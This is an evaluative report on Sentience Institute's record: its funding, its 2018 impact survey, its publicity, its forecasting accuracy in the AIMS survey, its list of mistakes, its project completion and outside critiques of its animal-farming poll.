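The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the institute in its main rounds for 2024, 2025 or 2026, though the lists don't show whether it applied. Longview Philanthropy and two other funders have become a new source of money for work on digital minds. Their *Request for Proposals* invited applications for applied work on the possible consciousness, sentience and moral status of AI systems. *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025), a review of the field on the EA Forum, describes this as the first large funding call specifically for the subject. In the 2025 summary, Pauketat didn't mention a grant from these funders, and asked donors to help "keep the (virtual) lights on".

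## How has the institute judged its own impact?

Sentience Institute seems to have published only one survey of its own influence, from around the start of 2018. Three of the 12 animal advocates who replied said the institute's research had significantly changed their views on an important question. Since then, it has mostly reported publicity, private conversations and academic papers, which are weak evidence that its work changed anyone's decisions.

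### The 2017 test

The founders decided early on what would count as failure. Kelly Anthis wrote in the 2017 post that the institute might "pivot to other movement-building work", such as recruiting and training talented young advocates, if it couldn't produce findings that significantly changed animal advocates' decisions. The institute had already considered two such projects, a job board and a short introductory book on effective animal advocacy. But Anthis didn't say how many decisions would have to change, or by when, so it's hard to tell which results would have qualified as failure.

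Anthis also assessed most of the year's projects. She thought the most important was a web page summarising the evidence on disputed questions in animal advocacy. She was less sure about a survey of researchers in the field, who were so few that many had based their views on one another's. She doubted that a more careful survey would be worth their time.

Anthis had hoped the poll on animal farming would get mainstream press coverage, but only specialist outlets such as VegNews and Plant Based News reported it. However, the poll seemed to change advocates' views more than she had expected. She gave no examples of advocates who had changed their minds. She concluded that the poll's overall impact was about what the institute had predicted.

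The case studies of nuclear power and the British antislavery movement worried her more, because they mostly supported strategies the institute already favoured. Anthis thought such results might be less valuable than surprising ones, but argued that they still improved the institute's estimates of how well each strategy works. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help much with the test, because advocates who already agreed with the institute had little reason to do anything differently after reading the studies.

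### The impact survey

Some advocates had already told the institute that its research had changed their views, and Anthis hoped to run a formal survey in December 2017 or January 2018. The institute's write-up has no date or named author, but it calls the survey the institute's first and mentions efforts to create vegetarians "in 2018", so the survey probably took place around the planned time.

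The institute had expected 20 or 30 responses to its survey and got 12. It hadn't pressed people to reply, because they were leaders in effective animal advocacy and it didn't want to waste their time. The replies were very positive overall, but most of the people it contacted were social connections who broadly shared its views. The institute wondered whether the praise was a sign that it hadn't been provocative enough, since it believed the movement needed significant changes, including from the people it had surveyed.

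The main question was whether the institute's research had significantly changed the respondent's views on at least one important question in effective animal advocacy:

- 3 said yes.
- 6 said no, and had not read a significant amount of the research.
- 4 said no, and had read a significant amount.

These figures add up to 13, but the institute reported 12 responses and did not explain the difference. One person may have given two answers, or one of the figures may be wrong.

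Several people said they answered no because the findings matched what they already thought, or because they had no earlier view on the topic. The institute had meant the question more broadly. It wrote that it should have told people to answer yes if they had formed a moderately strong view for the first time or become much more confident in an old one. More people might have said yes with that wording, but the institute didn't ask them again.

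Six of the leaders surveyed had read little of the institute's research, so their answers are weak evidence of how persuasive it was. Of the other seven or so, three said it had changed their views, which is a respectable result for an organisation less than a year old. But the institute may have had a problem with reach, since the six made up about half of a friendly group. The survey also covered views, while the 2017 test was about decisions.

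One respondent doubted that research could change the large animal organisations, because their strategies were so deeply embedded. This person suggested influencing the organisations' funders instead, or concentrating on the few advocates who respond to new evidence. Others praised the institute for studying how to end animal farming rather than how to create more vegetarians in the short term. Respondents disagreed about what the institute should do next. Several wanted more basic facts about factory farming, such as its estimates of how many animals live on factory farms, while one considered such work especially unpromising. Two suggested research on sentience, including in insects and digital minds, almost three years before the institute made artificial sentience a focus.

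The institute expected later surveys to be more useful, once it had published more research, but it doesn't seem to have published any later surveys. Faunalytics, which also does research for animal advocates, surveys the people who use its work every year, and its seventh survey received 593 valid responses (Faunalytics, 2026). Those people are a much broader group than the leaders Sentience Institute contacted, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but repeating the survey lets Faunalytics follow changes over time.

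Sentience Institute eventually moved away from advising animal advocates and towards work on digital minds, rather than recruitment or a job board. None of its published reasons for the change was that its research had failed the 2017 test.

### Publicity, conversations and papers

The institute got far more press in 2018, when Jacy Reese's book came out. It credited Reese with 14 of the 19 articles it listed that year. The other five included pieces in Vox, The Verge and Fast Company. Reese also spoke on BBC Radio 4, appeared at conferences, and gave 27 other talks on a tour of Oceania, Asia and Europe. The institute had hoped the book would persuade the public to see animal farming as an institutional problem rather than a matter of individual diet. The coverage shows that editors were interested in the subject, but the institute reported no evidence on whether readers had changed their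 minds.

Later publicity has the same limitation. A 2020 opinion article on Joaquin Phoenix's Oscars speech received more than 16,000 upvotes on Reddit. After ChatGPT came out, Jacy Reese Anthis gave radio and podcast interviews about digital minds and spoke to The Atlantic. Sentience Institute reported in 2023 that Anthis had also published two opinion articles, one of them titled "We Need an AI Rights Movement". That title is hard to reconcile with Harris's advice two years earlier against campaigning to the general public.

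Conversations with advocates could be better evidence, because advocates could tell the institute whether its advice had affected a decision. In 2019 Sentience Institute wrote that major organisations had asked for its advice on specific strategic decisions, but it did not say whether they had followed it. The next two summaries share a sentence about advising "many stakeholders". Confidentiality may explain the missing names, but the institute could still have described a decision without identifying who made it.

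As the institute turned to digital minds, it began to look for signs of its influence among academics. In 2022 it wrote that it was "heartened by replies from academics" who found its research useful for their own. It also started calls between organisations working on digital minds, which it expected to hold twice a year. After the second call, in January 2023, it reconsidered the idea because interest had fallen since the collapse of FTX. The institute seldom reports such problems with outreach in its later summaries.

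Peer-reviewed papers show that other researchers considered the work good enough to publish, but not that it led a company to design a chatbot differently or a legislator to change a bill. Use by others is better evidence of influence, and there is some for the AFT survey. Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems, includes the survey's results from 2017 to 2025. Lewis Bollard, who managed the EA Funds grants to the institute, suggested in a 2018 newsletter that the survey might show broad public support for reforms. The summaries would be more informative if the institute followed up examples like these.

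### Forecasts as a check on beliefs

Predicting results in advance gave the institute a better way to tell whether they were surprising. Before the first AIMS survey in 2021, its researchers publicly registered their predictions. For each question they gave an 80 per cent credible interval, a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) explained how the predictions could affect the institute's priorities. For example, if the public turned out to be much more opposed to AI rights than the researchers expected, the institute might put more resources into studying why.

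In the data Sentience Institute (2022) published, 53 of the 77 results, or 69 per cent, were inside the predicted ranges. Well-judged ranges would have contained about 62 results, so the researchers were somewhat overconfident. They underestimated 18 results and overestimated six. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that people showed more moral consideration for sentient AIs than the institute had expected.

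The end-of-year summary for 2022 gave only the six and the 18 wrong predictions, and said that the institute should "positively update". It left out the 53 correct predictions, so readers could easily think the researchers had done much worse than they had. The summary also described the errors as concerning moral concern for sentient AIs, but the 77 questions covered other subjects too, including whether AI is a threat, so a higher figure than expected was not always good news for AI rights.

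The institute also asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to predict five of the results before it published them. The users underestimated support for legal rights for sentient AI, support for a ban on developing it, and the threat people saw to future generations. They overestimated how many people believed AI could ever be sentient. These errors were broadly in the same direction as those of the institute's researchers, but the two groups made their predictions in different formats, so the institute could not compare their accuracy directly.

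The researchers changed the wording of four questions about animals and the environment after predicting the answers, and did not revise their predictions. The institute later listed this as a mistake. Also, only two of the four people making predictions counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, as the published percentages do. The exercise still has some value, but these problems are reasons not to read much into small prediction errors.

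### The list of mistakes

Sentience Institute also keeps a public list of its mistakes, modelled on those of the charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. It has 30 entries, 18 of them for 2017 and 2018, and leaves out a small number of mistakes for privacy. The 2023 summary still called it a "running list", but a copy from July 2026 had no entries after 2022. The institute's transparency page no longer seems to mention the list.

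Some entries concern research errors. In its first published estimates of factory farming, the institute used too low a figure for egg-laying hens, swapped two variables in the calculations for fish, and used the number of meat chickens sold in the US instead of the number alive at one time. These errors affected work that advocates valued, as several people in the impact survey had wanted more research of this kind.

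Many of the entries are about publicity. The institute thought Reese had probably spent a little too much time in 2018 speaking to local effective altruism and animal advocacy groups, which was less cost-effective than expected. A TEDx talk got tens of thousands of views, but its title, "The End of Animal Farming", kept it out of the top results for searches such as "vegan TED talks". The institute doubted that its podcast had been worth the effort, because few people listened to it. It seems to have cut back as a result, since the summaries list nine new episodes for 2020, four for 2021 and three for 2022.

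The list also differs from the 2017 post in its account of the antislavery study. In the post, Kelly Anthis wrote that leaving the study's deadline fairly open had been the right approach. In the list, the institute wrote that it had rushed to finish the study by the end of November and could have stopped the research earlier.

Most of the listed mistakes are practical ones that a small organisation could easily make and correct. The list doesn't cover larger questions, such as whether the institute chose the right subjects or should have repeated its impact survey. It is good evidence that the institute was willing to admit errors in its early years, but much weaker evidence of how well its strategy worked.

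### Plans and results

Readers can also judge the institute by whether it finished what it planned. Its 2021 post is the best place to start because it lists ten projects under way just as the institute was expanding its work on AI.

| Project under way in November 2021 | Result in later summaries |
|---|---|
| First AIMS survey | Published in 2022 |
| Fourth AFT survey | Published in 2022 |
| Survey on who shows moral concern for AIs | Published in 2022 |
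| Experiment on animal welfare reforms | Published in 2022 |
| History of research on AI rights | Published in 2022 |
| Paper on consciousness | Conference paper in 2022 |
| Experiment on 11 features of AIs | Published in 2024 |
| Study of values and goals in the AI field | Not listed as finished |
| Joint experiment on messages promoting plant-based diets | Not listed as finished |
| Blog posts leading to a "cause profile" | More posts, but no profile |

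Six of the ten came out within a year, which is good for a team this size. The experiment on the features of AIs didn't come out until May 2024, but it appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

The most important missing item is the cause profile, which was to explain to effective altruists why digital minds deserve more money and attention. The institute planned to finish it in 2022 or 2023, after about ten blog posts on the subject. The 2022 summary described it as partly a more rigorous version of Harris's essay on artificial sentience, and listed it among the projects that donations would support in 2023. The profile could have addressed the questions Harris had left open about whether the cause should be a priority. The summaries for 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't mention it, and the institute never explained to donors what had happened to it.

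The older plans for animal research fared worse. In 2018 the institute named nine priorities for future projects, several of them experiments on how to persuade people. It had finished at least two by 2022. One was the experiment on how news of plant-based and cultured meat affects opposition to animal farming. The other was a planned study of messages about reforms, which closely matches the completed experiment on welfare reforms. The institute used the list partly to argue for hiring another researcher, so it may not have had enough staff for the rest. It had also stopped giving priority to short-term experiments such as its large trial of advocacy messages, so it listed starting that trial among its mistakes for 2018.

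### Outside evaluations

Early outside opinions were mostly favourable. Peter Wildeford, a donor in the effective altruism movement, recommended the institute in December 2017 and gave it $2,500 of the $42,500 he was donating to four organisations. He thought its research was good and that animal advocates needed more basic work on which strategies to choose. He was less excited about its ideas for movement-building and public outreach, but thought they might be worth trying. He knew the founders, though not as a close friend. Like the manager of EA Funds, he judged whether the research was promising, because it was too early to say much about its effects.

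Animal Charity Evaluators examined the 2017 poll in more detail and praised the institute for using a census-balanced sample, publishing its data and committing in advance to release the results. Researchers at Oklahoma State University had repeated the survey in January 2018 and got similar answers. Animal Charity Evaluators disclosed that the poll's author had once worked there and that some of its staff were friends with people at the institute.

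Its main criticism was that the answers seemed contradictory. Almost half of respondents supported a ban on slaughterhouses, yet 97 per cent agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. That statement combined two ideas, so it was unclear which one people were agreeing with. Misunderstanding could explain only part of the conflict, because about 73 per cent of those who supported a ban in the Oklahoma State survey said they had known it would mean they couldn't eat meat. Animal Charity Evaluators thought that people might be giving socially acceptable answers, or that their beliefs didn't match their behaviour. Sentience Institute also acknowledged in its survey report that earlier questions could have affected answers to later ones.

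A stronger challenge came in 2022, when other researchers asked 2,698 Americans about a proposal to make slaughterhouses illegal. They presented arguments for and against the ban and asked people to explain their answers. Only 15.7 per cent supported it and 67.7 per cent opposed it. The researchers warned that advocates who relied on the earlier polls could run costly campaigns that failed. The institute's poll was its clearest early example of changing advocates' minds, but that change did good only if the advocates' new strategy was better than their old one.

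Jacy Reese Anthis replied that no wording is neutral and that the arguments in the new poll had favoured opponents of a ban. The 2021 AFT survey had also presented two sides, describing a ban on animal farming as a way to reduce harm to humans and animals. Support for the ban averaged 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 was the strongest support. Anthis still thought the evidence as a whole should make advocates somewhat more willing to try radical approaches. The other researchers disagreed and recommended testing specific proposals and messages before building a campaign on them.
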